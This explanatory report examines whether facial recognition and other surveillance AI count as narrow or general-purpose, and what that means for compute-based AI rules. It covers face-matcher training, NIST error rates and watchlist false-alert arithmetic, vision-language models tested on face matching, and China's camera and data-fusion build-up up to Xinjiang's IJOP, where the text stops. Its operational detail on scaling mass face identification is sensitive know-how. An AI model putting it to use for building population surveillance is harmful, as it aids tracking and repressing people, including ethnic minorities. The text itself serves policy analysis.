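# Facial recognition and other surveillance AI: narrow or general-purpose, and what the answer means for AI rules and export controls

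## What "narrow" and "general-purpose" mean for surveillance AI

Surveillance AI is software that searches footage of people, or information about them, for the ones its operators want to find. The best-known kind is facial recognition, which identifies a face in an image by comparing it with stored faces. Other kinds read number plates, flag odd behaviour on video, or sift social media posts. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) describes entrenched autocracies as eager users of such tools, though more open political systems are adopting them too.

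A face-matching model is narrow because it does one task, while a chatbot is general-purpose because it can draft emails, translate menus and do many other things. The face matcher may still be more useful to a police state that wants to find one person among millions. Yet lawmakers and researchers have written much of the recent work on AI rules with chatbots in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies the main emerging approach as tying extra scrutiny to the amount of computing used to train a model, a measure that picks out the largest chatbots and similar models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concentrates on general-purpose systems and excludes narrow ones, such as self-driving cars. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by 96 experts for the governments that met at the Bletchley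 Park summit, had already excluded narrow AI while acknowledging that it can pose significant risks. Its successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the focus further to risks at the frontier of AI capability and dropped privacy and bias, which the 2025 edition had covered.

The 2025 edition focuses on general-purpose AI on the grounds that it has advanced fastest and researchers understand its risks least. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that narrow systems have long been used in surveillance, whereas the fear that AI might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon arrived with general-purpose models. The paper also notes that for about a decade policymakers designed their tools around narrow AI in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits, so it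 is mainly the newer rules that leave out facial recognition.

### How each kind of model learns

Wang and colleagues distinguish task-specific from general-purpose models by how developers build them. A task-specific model, which most people call narrow, almost always comes from supervised learning. Developers choose a task and collect examples of it, each pairing an input with the right answer. For a number-plate reader, an example is a photograph of a plate paired with the characters printed on it. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the right ones. Developers hope it will also read plates it has never seen, and they test it on examples held back from training. Because the model has only one task, its test score is a fair guide to how well it does that task, and anyone else who tests it on the same examples should get the same score.

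A general-purpose model is first trained on broad data without a specific task in mind. Its developers use self-supervision, in which both the question and the answer come from the data. For a language model, they hide random words in a vast body of text and train the model to fill in the blanks. Image models learn by a different procedure, but still without hand-made labels. To guess the missing words, a language model has to build an internal representation of how words relate to one another, which it can then use to summarise, answer questions and do other tasks that nobody trained it to do. General-purpose models usually have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, but Wang and colleagues treat size as a common feature, not as part of the definition. Their definition does require that the model have no specific task beyond the fill-in-the-blanks exercise, which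 also makes these models hard to examine because there is no single task to score.

Suppose a police force takes a vision-language model, which accepts images or video together with text, and fine-tunes it, meaning they train the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, until it only flags street fights. The product has one job, but on Wang and colleagues' account the model inside it is still general-purpose because it still uses the representation it acquired in broad training. Fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, whereas moving a task-specific model to a new task usually means building another from scratch. The police don't need to know how the original developers built the model, and those developers need never have thought about street fights. The *International AI Safety Report* reaches the same conclusion by a different test. It counts a model as general-purpose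 if the model can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if people can adapt it to do so, and narrowing the model later does not change its status.

Neither test is fully reliable. Wang and colleagues concede that developers build some self-supervised systems for a single task, and that engineers can sometimes adapt a task-specific model to a related task with a little new data, though this is less common. The bigger practical difficulty is that classifying a surveillance product requires knowing how its maker trained it, which vendors do not always disclose. A rival vendor could train a narrow fight alarm from labelled clips alone, and the two alarms might behave identically on the street.

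### Three things that "general" can describe

Some of the confusion in this debate comes from treating a model and a system as the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report* compares a model to an engine, with GPT-4 as the model and the ChatGPT app as a system built around it. In facial recognition surveillance, the model is the trained network that compares faces, and the system is the whole product, including the cameras, the database of faces, the software and the officers who act on its alerts. "General" can describe the model, the system or the market for the product, so people often use the same word to make three different claims.

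The distinction can refer to the range of tasks a model can do, which is the sense Wang and colleagues have in mind. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, places older video analytics at the narrow end because it detects only a limited set of objects. He says developers had to train it laboriously on those objects, and it still often performs poorly. Broader models are now coming into use. *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, an article in The Decoder summarising a Financial Times investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents, describes local authorities equipping millions of old cameras with computer vision and language models.

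"General-purpose" can also describe the range of uses a product can serve, and a model with a single task can be part of a product with many uses. A phone unlocks by comparing one face with its owner's stored face, while a police camera over a station entrance compares every passing face with a stored watchlist of people the police are looking for. The core task in both is to judge whether two images show the same person. Brookings (2022) found the technology in identity checks at banks and gyms as well as in the repression of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in China. It pointed out that the mundane uses can contribute to the harsh ones, since better data from paying customers helps companies make their software more accurate.

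"General-purpose" can also describe the breadth of a whole system. The standard example is in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. In KUNC's *Civil rights advocates say laws need to catch up with AI technology* (2023), the anthropologist Darren Byler describes software that tracks phones and number plates and recognises patterns in people's behaviour, with facial recognition among its most important tools. An official can type in a name, see where that person is, then trace their movements back over previous days. The system covers a registered population of 25 million. Outsiders do not know exactly how it works, and Byler's account rests on interviews and papers in Chinese law-enforcement journals. But nothing in his account requires a model that can do many things. The breadth can come from a fusion platform, software that combines records from cameras, phones,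 checkpoints and files into one profile or alert.

Most definitions of general-purpose AI fit the Xinjiang case badly. The 2025 safety report defines a general-purpose system as one based on a general-purpose model, so a platform made entirely of narrow parts does not qualify, however much of a person's life it covers. If the police add a language model to help officers search the records, it becomes unclear whether the platform qualifies. The definition suits a chat app with one model, but it is much harder to say whether a platform with dozens of models is "based on" any one of them.

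### Training compute

Regulators who want to single out the most powerful models usually measure training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that many AI data centres use, which can perform 312 trillion such operations a second. In a week, or 604,800 seconds, it can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This total is different from the chip's speed, which engineers write as FLOP/s.

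A single A100 chip running at full speed takes about a year to reach 10²² FLOP. A thousand of them take about a year to reach 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom run at full speed. Wang and colleagues estimate that large general-purpose models use, on average, roughly 100 times the compute of earlier systems, so a threshold set to cover the leading chatbots can be far above the compute used for an ordinary face-matching system.

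Heim and Koessler favour such thresholds because compute tracks a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They consider compute a crude proxy for risk, useful only as a first filter, and say that some models trained with little compute could still be dangerous.

### The argument under test

With these terms in place, it is possible to write down an argument that turns up in pieces across the debate:

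1. The AI behind state surveillance is mostly narrow.
2. Rules and controls aimed at frontier general-purpose models do not reach narrow AI.
3. So those rules and controls neither curb state surveillance nor need to cover it, and surveillance requires rules of its own.

This argument is reconstructed from several sources, none of which makes the whole case. *Global Frameworks for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Öge and Quintin, 2025) comes closest to its first and last lines. The paper classes facial recognition as narrow AI, describes authoritarian governments using it to monitor citizens, suppress dissent and control minorities, and proposes governance that adapts as the technology changes. Its criticism, however, is that existing rules on facial recognition are fragmented and weak, and it does not cover what frontier rules leave out.

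PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty to halt the development of more powerful general AI. Its proposal does not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and the group says almost all existing AI would stay legal. Software that recognises faces is also image recognition, so an exemption based only on narrowness would cover it too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, with carve-outs for "safe, application-specific AI activities" such as self-driving cars. The paper also lists mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI. Negotiators would have to decide whether a police face matcher counts as "safe", but the answer would hardly matter for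 a model that takes less than 10²² FLOP to train, because runs of that size would need no approval.

Premise 1 is the easier of the two to challenge. *The Party's AI* (2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that the Chinese Communist Party uses large language models and other AI to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it starts. Together with the camera upgrades that The Decoder describes, this means that the "mostly" in Premise 1 could stop being true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, goes further and argues that the need for human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule, and that more capable AI could loosen that limit.

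Premise 2 is also open to question. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that compute-based policies overlook commercial foundation models (another name for general-purpose ones) in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. If that is right, a rule aimed at general-purpose models can still miss surveillance that runs on them, because its compute threshold is too high or because it applies to training and not to what a buyer does afterwards. The line between what frontier rules catch and what they miss would then differ from the line between general-purpose and narrow.

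Even if both premises hold, they show only that frontier rules leave most surveillance AI alone. Line 3 also treats this as acceptable, which assumes that use-based rules can regulate those systems adequately instead. Such rules apply because of what a system is for, whatever model it contains. Heim and Koessler assume something similar when they leave risky low-compute models partly to other regulation. The assumption is easier to accept where courts can enforce use-based rules against the police than where the police answer to nobody. The argument also depends heavily on what "mostly" counts. A language model that reads every incident report for a city's police command would be one component among thousands of cameras and matchers, but it could easily matter more than most of them.

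## How facial recognition works and how specialised its models are

Facial recognition is the strongest support for Premise 1, that the AI behind state surveillance is mostly narrow. Its core is a network whose only function is to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers. The rest of the product prepares the picture or uses the numbers.

### From a camera frame to an alert

The software first finds the faces in a frame, usually with a separate small model that draws a box around each one. It then aligns each face by locating a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture so that these points always fall in the same place. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested three dedicated face matchers, using five landmarks and cropping each face to 112 by 112 pixels,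 about the size of a thumbnail.

The recognition network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Two embeddings should be similar only when the photographs show the same person. To compare them, the software can treat each as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) describes computing and comparing embeddings as the usual design of modern face recognition, whether at borders, in police work or on phones.

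In the last step, the software reports a match if the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the system. MagFace, one of the matchers that Estrada-Real and colleagues tested, wrongly matched about one pair of strangers in 18 at a threshold of 0.134, and one pair in 10,000 at 0.320.

The same network can serve two kinds of task. In one-to-one verification, the software checks a claimed identity, for example by comparing a traveller's face at a passport gate with the photograph in the passport. In one-to-many identification, the person has not claimed an identity, and the software compares the face with every entry in a stored gallery, which might hold a few thousand wanted people or a country's whole population.

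Police use identification in two ways. After a robbery, a detective can search with a still from a shop camera and review a ranked list of the closest faces, so a threshold isn't strictly necessary. A live camera at a station entrance needs one, because officers can't check a list of candidates for every passer-by. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, scores the two kinds of search separately. It recommends using the results with a threshold for automated uses where false positives must be rare and people seldom step in, such as boarding an aircraft.

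An operator needs one usable photograph to add someone to a watchlist. The software computes and stores the photograph's embedding without retraining the network. This works because developers train the network to distinguish faces in general, including those of people who were not in the training data.

### How developers train the network

Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed what became one of the most widely used training methods. Developers collect photographs labelled by person. During training, the network keeps a direction for each person in the collection, called that person's centre. It then gradually adjusts its embeddings so that each photograph points towards the right centre and away from all the others. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is:

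$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{A_i}{A_i + B_i}$$

$$A_i = \exp\big(s\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)\big), \qquad B_i = \sum_{j\neq y_i}\exp\big(s\cos\theta_j\big)$$

- $N$ is the number of photographs in the batch, and $i$ picks out one of them.
- $y_i$ is the person whom photograph $i$ really shows, and $j$ runs over everyone else in the training set.
- $\theta_j$ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the centre of person $j$, so $\theta_{y_i}$ is the angle to the correct centre.
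- $s$ is a scaling factor. Geometrically it is the radius of the sphere on which the embeddings lie, and a larger value makes the loss react more sharply to small differences in angle.
- $m$ is the angular margin, a fixed angle that the formula adds to $\theta_{y_i}$.

$A_i$ is the network's score for the right person, and $B_i$ is the sum of its scores for everyone else. The fraction $p_i$ is the share of the network's confidence that goes to the right person. When $p_i$ is close to 1, its logarithm and the loss are both close to 0. The loss grows as $p_i$ falls towards 0.

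The margin deliberately makes training harder than correct identification requires. Take $s = 64$ and $m = 0.5$ radians, or about 29 degrees. Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from its own person's centre and 60 degrees from a stranger's, and ignore everyone else. The network already identifies the right person, so without a margin the loss would be practically zero and training would have almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as about 69, which is further than the stranger's 60, and the loss rises to about 8.7. The loss becomes small only when the true angle falls below about 31 degrees. Over millions of photographs, this packs each person's embeddings into a tight cluster with empty space around it. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) credits the method with helping networks handle people who were not in the training set.

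After training, developers can discard the centres and keep the network, which can't read a number plate or describe a scene. The training method is easier to reuse for other tasks than the model is. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) includes the same loss among those for training networks to recognise speakers by their voices, but those networks have to learn from recordings, and a face-matching model would be no use for that task.

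General vision models learn from very different data than face matchers do. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images through self-supervision, in its comparison. A face matcher learns only from faces labelled by identity, with a loss that rewards only telling people apart, so it fits Wang and colleagues' description of a task-specific model very closely.

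### How often the software is wrong

A matcher can make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that the software accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of image pairs showing the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little without the other. Researchers sometimes summarise accuracy in a single number, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

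NIST fixes the false match rate and then reports how often each algorithm misses a true match. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026, covers 451 developers.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Misses, best developer | Misses, median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
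| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1 million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, heads turned 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1 million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1 million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

On good photographs, even the median product misses fewer than one match in a hundred. The products differ much more on bad ones. When the two photographs being compared show the head at very different angles, the median developer's software misses 16 times as many people as the best. The kiosk photographs are the closest in the table to surveillance footage, since no operator supervises them, many faces tilt down and some are partly out of frame, but the people in them are standing still and co-operating. Recognising people in a crowd hurrying past a camera on a pole is probably harder still, and none of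 these tests covers it.

In one-to-many tests, NIST counts errors per search instead of per pair. A miss means failing to find someone who is in the gallery, and a false alarm means matching the wrong person. NIST (2021) defines both rates in terms of the gallery's size and the threshold, because a larger gallery gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. NEC (2026), a Japanese company, reported an error rate of 0.06% in NIST's February 2026 results when its software searched photographs of 12 million people. By August, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said it ranked first in every mugshot category, including the gallery of 12 million, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it gave no error rates. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* put Idemia's success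 rate with 12 million mugshots at 99.88% in February 2023. If the companies are quoting the same measure, the best miss rate halved in three years, from 0.12% to 0.06%.

Progress beyond that may be slow. ROC, an American vendor, pointed out in a 2025 talk that some photographs are so poor that all the best algorithms fail on them. It suggested that the most anyone can do in practice is have the software flag and reject them.

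Chinese developers led or shared the lead in several of these rankings in 2023 and 2024. In the February 2023 one-to-many results, CloudWalk led in several categories, including visa photographs searched against border photographs and mugshots in profile, and SenseTime led in mugshots searched with webcam pictures. In March 2024 another Chinese company, Megvii, tied for first in the one-to-one test, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024). These tests use photographs from American government files, and a company can enter its best laboratory model without selling it to anyone. Even so, the results are strong evidence that Chinese face matching did not lag behind in those years.

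### Why tiny error rates still produce many false alerts

If a city's cameras captured 1 million faces a day and the system checked each one against a watchlist of 10,000 people, it would make 10 billion comparisons a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, the setting NIST uses for border photographs, the police would receive about 10,000 false alerts a day, compared with about 100 at a rate of one in 100 million.

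The same rate of one in a million would be excellent on a phone, which makes a single comparison when a stranger picks it up. On the street, the software makes 10,000 comparisons for each passer-by, so about one in a hundred innocent people sets off an alert. Suppose 20 people on the watchlist walk past and the software catches them all. With 10,000 false alerts, about one alert in 500 is genuine, and officers will soon stop responding to them. With 100 false alerts, one in six is genuine, which a police force could work with.

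False alerts also increase in proportion to the size of the watchlist. If the police expand it from 10,000 names to 1 million, even the stricter setting produces 10,000 false alerts a day. A government that wants to watch everyone therefore has to accept many false alerts, improve the pictures, or rule out lookalikes with other information, such as a phone's location.

On good photographs, today's software can almost certainly achieve a false match rate of one in 100 million comparisons. According to ROC, NIST's mugshot rankings allow three false alarms per thousand searches. If NIST applies that limit to its gallery of 12 million, the rate is one false match in about 4 billion comparisons. But three false alarms per thousand searches would mean 3,000 a day in the imaginary city, which runs a million searches daily. It is less clear whether the software can achieve one in 100 million on street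 footage, because a stricter threshold causes more misses and blurred faces already cause many.

The arithmetic also holds only if errors are spread evenly, and they aren't. NIST's one-to-one tests exclude comparisons between men and women, which seldom produce a false match. Such comparisons would make up perhaps half the total in a mixed crowd, so a quoted rate of one in a million could give closer to 5,000 false alerts than 10,000. As Öztürk and colleagues recount, NIST has also repeatedly found large differences in error rates between demographic groups, and these persist across algorithms. A city could meet its target on average while stopping members of one minority far more often than everyone else.

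### How much computing power it takes to train a face matcher

The number of operations needed to train one of these models is roughly the number of training images, times the number of passes over them, times the operations the network performs on one image, times 3. The 3 accounts for a forward run through the network to get an answer and a backward run, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, to work out the corrections.

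42 million images × 20 passes × 3 × 24 billion operations ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The number of images comes from *WebFace260M* (2021), for which Zhu, Huang and colleagues compiled a list of 4 million names, gathered 260 million face pictures from the internet, and cleaned them down to 42 million pictures of 2 million people. As far as they knew, it was then the largest public training set for face recognition. The other two inputs are assumptions. Twenty passes is a plausible length for a training run, and 24 billion operations is about right for a 100-layer network of the type face researchers use on small crops. Comparing each image with all 2 million centres would add less than a tenth to the computation.

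An A100 chip would finish this computation in a little over two days at full speed, or in about a week at a more realistic third of full speed. The total is roughly 1/165 of the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would start to require approval, and about 1/165,000 of the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

Commercial developers may well use more compute. Zhu and colleagues offered their dataset partly to close the gap between academic and industrial data, so companies were presumably training on larger collections. But a developer with ten times as many images and a network that needs ten times as much compute per image would still need only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Face matching would therefore remain far below the compute thresholds meant for frontier models even if both assumed inputs were badly wrong.

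### Can general-purpose models match faces?

Facial recognition would be harder to call narrow if a general-purpose model could match faces as well as a dedicated one. A police force could then show pairs of faces to a vision-language model instead. Researchers have been testing such models on this task, and the results have improved quickly, though not at the settings that surveillance needs.

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. Even those two had a lot of room for improvement. However, the scores can't be compared with those of a face-matching system, because the questions covered 14 tasks and picking the best of several options is easier to get right by luck than deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

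*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open multimodal language models on six standard collections of face pairs, half showing the same person and half showing different people. The models answered a yes-or-no question about each pair. Guessing would score 50%, and several models did no better. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, while a dedicated face matcher using a fairly ordinary 50-layer network averaged 97.3%.

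The general model did worse on some tests than its average suggests. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, an old and relatively easy collection of web photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93.3% and the matcher 99.8%. On pairs of photographs taken 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.0% and the matcher 98.3%. Larger general models were not reliably better. A newer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did worse on average than the 7-billion-parameter version. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel suggest that such models learn to describe a person's appearance without learning the finer details that distinguish one person from another. They tested no commercial models because the licences on the face collections did not allow it.

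Öztürk and colleagues reached a similar result in March 2026 with a harder test. They asked nine open models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, to score from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to be the same person. The best general model had an equal error rate of 8.5% on a set with many pictures of each person and 34.4% on a set with fewer. When they allowed one false match in a thousand, no model found more than about 26% of the true matches. They did not test a dedicated matcher on the same pictures. They relied on published results to conclude that none of the models approaches dedicated systems, but the gaps are so large that this conclusion is hard to doubt.

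The errors also affected different groups. On the larger sets of pictures, white people had the highest error rates in five of the eight models that gave usable scores. Earlier research on ordinary matchers had more often found the worst results for people with darker skin. On the other benchmark, African faces had the worst results in all eight models. A police force that switched to a general model couldn't assume that its old bias checks were still valid.

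In August 2026, Estrada-Real and colleagues reported a surprising result in which a general-purpose model seemed to beat dedicated face matchers. They tested four open vision-language models on 200,000 pairs of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The best, Gemma4-31B, had an equal error rate of 1.30%, against 5.57% for MagFace, the best dedicated matcher on that measure. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the result was close to a tie, with Gemma missing 6.9% of true matches and the best dedicated matcher missing 6.1%.

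There are reasons to distrust the vision-language models' win over the specialised matchers. The vision-language models saw the whole picture at 250 by 250 pixels, with hair, clothes and background, while the matchers saw only small crops of the face. Labeled Faces in the Wild has been public for years, so the general models may have trained on it, as Estrada-Real and colleagues acknowledge. The matchers' scores are also strangely poor, given that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's matcher got 99.8% on the standard pairs from the same collection. Their miss rate stays at about 6% even as the threshold rises. A likely explanation is an error before the recognition step, such as the software cropping the wrong face from pictures with several people in them. If so, the gap between Gemma and MagFace reflects that error as much as any difference in how well they recognise faces.

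At a false match rate of one in 10,000, Gemma missed 21.4% of true matches, while the dedicated matchers missed about 6%. Estrada-Real and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the coarse scores that vision-language models give, mostly in steps of 0.05, which leave few places to put a threshold. Combining three models lowered the equal error rate to 1.06%, but the combination missed 30.5% of true matches at the one-in-10,000 rate. NIST's border test uses a rate of one in a million, which is a hundred times stricter. The benchmark has only 100,000 pairs of strangers, too few to measure that rate or one in 100 million.

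General-purpose models are closing the gap with dedicated face matchers on easy image pairs at lenient match thresholds, and may have closed it. The evidence still favours dedicated matchers by a wide margin in the conditions that matter most for a live watchlist. The main uncertainty is that none of these comparisons includes a leading commercial model from 2026.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. In Öztürk and colleagues' study, each model took about 20 days on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, to score 10,000 comparisons between sets of pictures. That is more chip time than the estimate above for training a matcher from scratch. The sets held about 20 pictures each, which implies some 4 million pairs and around 0.4 seconds a pair. At that speed, the imaginary city's 10 billion daily comparisons would need nearly 50,000 H100s running around the clock. A dedicated matcher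 computes one embedding for each passing face and then compares short lists of numbers, which takes very little computation.

General models can also compare faces without generating text. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) takes embeddings directly from the models' vision component and compares them by cosine similarity, as a matcher would. Some of the models did well on face verification without any training for it. This method avoids most of the computation, but it also makes the general model work much like an ordinary matcher.

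More likely, a dedicated matcher would search the watchlist and a general model would examine the few resulting alerts. The general model could explain its verdict in words, as Estrada-Real and colleagues hoped, but their examples show that it can also justify a wrong match. For one wrongly matched pair, Gemma gave a score of 0.92 and described the nearly identical eyes, nose and mouth in detail. The description fitted the pictures, so an officer who read it would probably have felt more confident in the wrong match.

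A vision-language model can name a face only if it learned the person's appearance in training. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5, an open model of this kind, could reliably name only Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the celebrities tested, and mistook Lionel Messi for Cristiano Ronaldo. A watchlist matcher, by contrast, needs only a stored photograph of the person.

### When a face matcher starts as a general model

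Developers can also fine-tune a general vision model on faces. According to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), the general models CLIP and DINOv2 identify faces well above chance before fine-tuning, but fall short of dedicated networks, especially on uncontrolled photographs. After fine-tuning, they become competitive, even when developers have few face images.

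Such a matcher is hard to classify. It is general-purpose under Wang and colleagues' definition, like any other fine-tuned general model. But fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it gains a new one. A version of CLIP that has lost much of its ability to recognise dogs, cars and kitchens is a poor example of a general model. Fine-tuning also complicates the compute estimate. It might take far less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the original training took much more, and a compute threshold could count either figure depending on its wording.

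FaceLLM-8B is a version of InternVL3, a vision-language model, fine-tuned to analyse faces. The fine-tuning raised the average score only from 72.1% to 74.0% in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's test, but FaceLLM-8B had the lowest error rate on both benchmarks in Öztürk and colleagues' test. It still answers questions in words, so it remains a general type of model with extra training on one subject.

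A method called LAFS falls between narrow and general-purpose AI. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how it trains a model on unlabelled pictures of faces before the model learns to tell people apart. LAFS borrows this self-supervision from general models but applies it only to faces.

The survey also found that general pretraining helps less as the collection of face data grows, which is a reason to expect ordinary matchers to persist. Large collections of faces are not hard to get, particularly for a government that already photographs its citizens for identity cards. Hybrid matchers make more sense for a small developer with a few thousand labelled faces than for a company with tens of millions.

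## The surveillance platforms China built before language models

Face-matching software can only estimate whether two pictures show the same person. To learn where that person lives, what they drive and whom they meet, police need other records and a way to connect them. Between about 2003 and 2020, Chinese authorities bought millions of cameras, recognition software for particular tasks, and platforms to combine the results.

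### From Safe Cities to Sharp Eyes

Much of what outsiders know about this build-up comes from procurement notices, in which Chinese authorities invite bids for equipment or announce who won. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed some 76,000 notices published between 2004 and May 2020. The notices are better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they got, since a local government can order software and never get it working.

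ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* traces the cameras to a series of national campaigns. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, launched Safe Cities in 2003. Skynet followed in 2005 and was meant to provide round-the-clock coverage of major streets, schools and business centres, with 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities. Smart Cities, which began in 2012, added data from internet-connected devices. These campaigns concentrated on urban areas, so in 2015 nine state and Communist Party bodies set out a policy called Sharp Eyes to cover the countryside and link rural systems with urban ones. Its goal was video coverage of every "key public space" by the end of 2020.

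Local officials treated the campaigns as more or less one project. They bought similar equipment under Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and some procurement notices mention several campaigns. The number of surveillance procurement notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile. In 2019, authorities in a third of China's counties bought surveillance equipment. Contracts that mention Sharp Eyes totaled more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) between 2016 and 2020.

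Most of the cameras were not specialised for facial recognition. Among the winning bids that ChinaFile analysed, one used the phrase "human face" in 2009, about 350 did in 2018 and 470 in 2019. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it specified facial recognition for only five, three at the bus station and two at a temple popular with tourists. The police could use facial recognition more widely than these counts suggest, because face-matching software works with any camera whose pictures are sharp enough.

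Local governments built their camera systems separately. The cameras did not form one national network, and no single database held all the records. A system that followed someone closely in one county could lose them when they crossed into the next. Officials were still looking to buy software to connect these systems when ChinaFile's records end.

### Plates, bodies, voices and walks

The recognition software in these systems came in separate parts, each for a different task. Reading a number plate is easier than matching a face, because the characters on a plate come from a small set and don't age. A plate reader becomes much more useful when other software looks up the numbers it reads. In 2016 officials in a district of Jinan, in eastern China, wanted a system that would text the police whenever a vehicle entered the district for the first time. The model only has to read the plate,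 and an ordinary database search can then check whether the number has appeared before.

ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes other single tasks that a narrow model can do. A notice from the north-eastern province of Liaoning required equipment that could recognise more than a hundred makes and several thousand models of car, with 97% certainty by day and 93% at night. Officials elsewhere wanted alarms for crowds gathering, people pacing back and forth, or vehicles entering a marked area. Officials in Guangxi and Beijing wanted facial recognition systems that could tell whether a person was Uyghur.

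Re-identification means finding the same person again on a different camera, even when the face is hidden. The usual method resembles face matching, except that the network computes an embedding of the whole body and so relies heavily on clothes and build. It can work for hours but fails when the person changes clothes, so it is most useful combined with a face matcher. The Liaoning notice mentions a camera that could connect faces with bodies, number plates and vehicles. Once one camera has captured the face, the police can identify the person on other cameras by their clothes and build. Some authorities also wanted software that would draw a person's route on a map from several pictures of their face. After the matching is done, the software only has to sort the pictures by time and place.

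Voice and gait recognition are narrow too. Chinese authorities have used AI from private companies to identify people in telephone calls, and in Xinjiang they required passport applicants to provide voice samples. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, which helps when they are too far away for their faces to be seen clearly. The Chinese company Watrix was marketing it to police by 2018, but ChinaFile's survey of cameras and software does not mention it, and it was probably a minor part of China's surveillance.

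The police connected these parts with lists and databases. In 2019, a district Party commission in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold, so operators could accept many false alerts for a fugitive but few for a petty thief. Two counties in Gansu wanted to give everyone on camera a daily risk score, with points for entering an area for the first time, appearing in a "high-risk zone", or going in and not coming out. A face matcher would identify the people, but calculating their scores would require only addition.

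In 2017 police in Xiangfang, a district of Harbin, sought a platform with several analysis modules. One would combine a person's phone data, train tickets and hotel stays. Another would link people who had stayed at the same hotel, used the same internet café or taken the same plane. These are standard database operations, though on a frightening scale. But a module meant to predict terrorism from existing case files would probably have needed machine learning. It is not known whether this module ever worked.

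### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The authorities in Xinjiang took this integration further than anywhere else in China. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a fusion platform that gathers records on the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch calls it "the system of systems" in BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*.

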